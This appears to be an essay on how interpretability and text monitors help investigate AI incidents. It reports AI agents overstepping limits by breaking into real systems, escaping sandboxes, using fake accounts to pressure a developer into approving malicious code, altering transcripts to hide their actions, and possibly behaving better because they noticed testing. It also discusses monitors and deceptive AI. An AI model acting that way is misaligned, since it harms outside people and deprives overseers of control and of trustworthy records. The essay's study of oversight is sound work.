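Investigators can still learn a lot from text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because some transcripts had been left out of the search. Staff came across those transcripts while gathering material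 for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. More elaborate analysis of activations would not have prevented the original omission, because nobody had included those transcripts in the earlier search.

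AISI itself reported another incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had real internet access and was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

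Lindsey wants interpretability to help explain such incidents after people have found them, and their causes can be hard to determine. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models may have improved, or they may have noticed they were being tested. The same question was still in dispute a year after the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

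The outside investigators' 91-page report on OpenAI's most serious incident, by contrast, never mentions activations or interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents working on a security benchmark escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved.

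OpenAI said that its monitor for written reasoning, which had not been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, a simpler method than interpretability would have been enough to raise the alarm. Explaining the incident afterwards was harder because the agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of those it evaluated. Activations recorded at the time could have provided separate evidence, although nobody has shown that current tools work on such long and complicated episodes.

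### Nanda on deceptive AI

Several months before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable ways to tell whether a superintelligent system is safe. Nanda still thought interpretability was worth funding as one of several layers of defence. People often favour it because judging a model by its behaviour is flawed, but he thinks this is a double standard, since methods that look inside a model are unreliable too. He would combine these methods with honeypots, extra training to make a model more forthcoming, and other checks.

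The value of another layer depends on which cases it catches. If $T$ is a monitor that reads text and $I$ is one that reads activations, the share of dangerous cases that escape both is

$$P(T \text{ misses}) \times P(I \text{ misses} \mid T \text{ misses})$$

Suppose a text monitor misses 10% of cases. If a second monitor catches half of those, 5% of all cases go undetected, but if it catches a tenth of them, 9% do. The second monitor's accuracy on the other 90% doesn't affect this figure. The NLA results on unspoken recognition of tests are encouraging because they concern what a text monitor would miss, but they don't measure how often an NLA would catch a dangerous act that the text monitor missed.

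The extra layer can be simple. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

One reader of Nanda's post added that a company may need to convince other people that its model is deceptive, and evidence from activations may not persuade them. One way around this is to find evidence that people can read for themselves, as happened with Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian, where the descriptions led to faulty training examples. Claims about a model's unspoken motives seldom lead to evidence this easy to inspect.

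Independent checks would help. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review the Claude incidents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and several NLAs for open models, so other researchers can measure how often the NLAs' descriptions are wrong. Repeating the audits of Claude itself would require access to its activations, which Anthropic controls.
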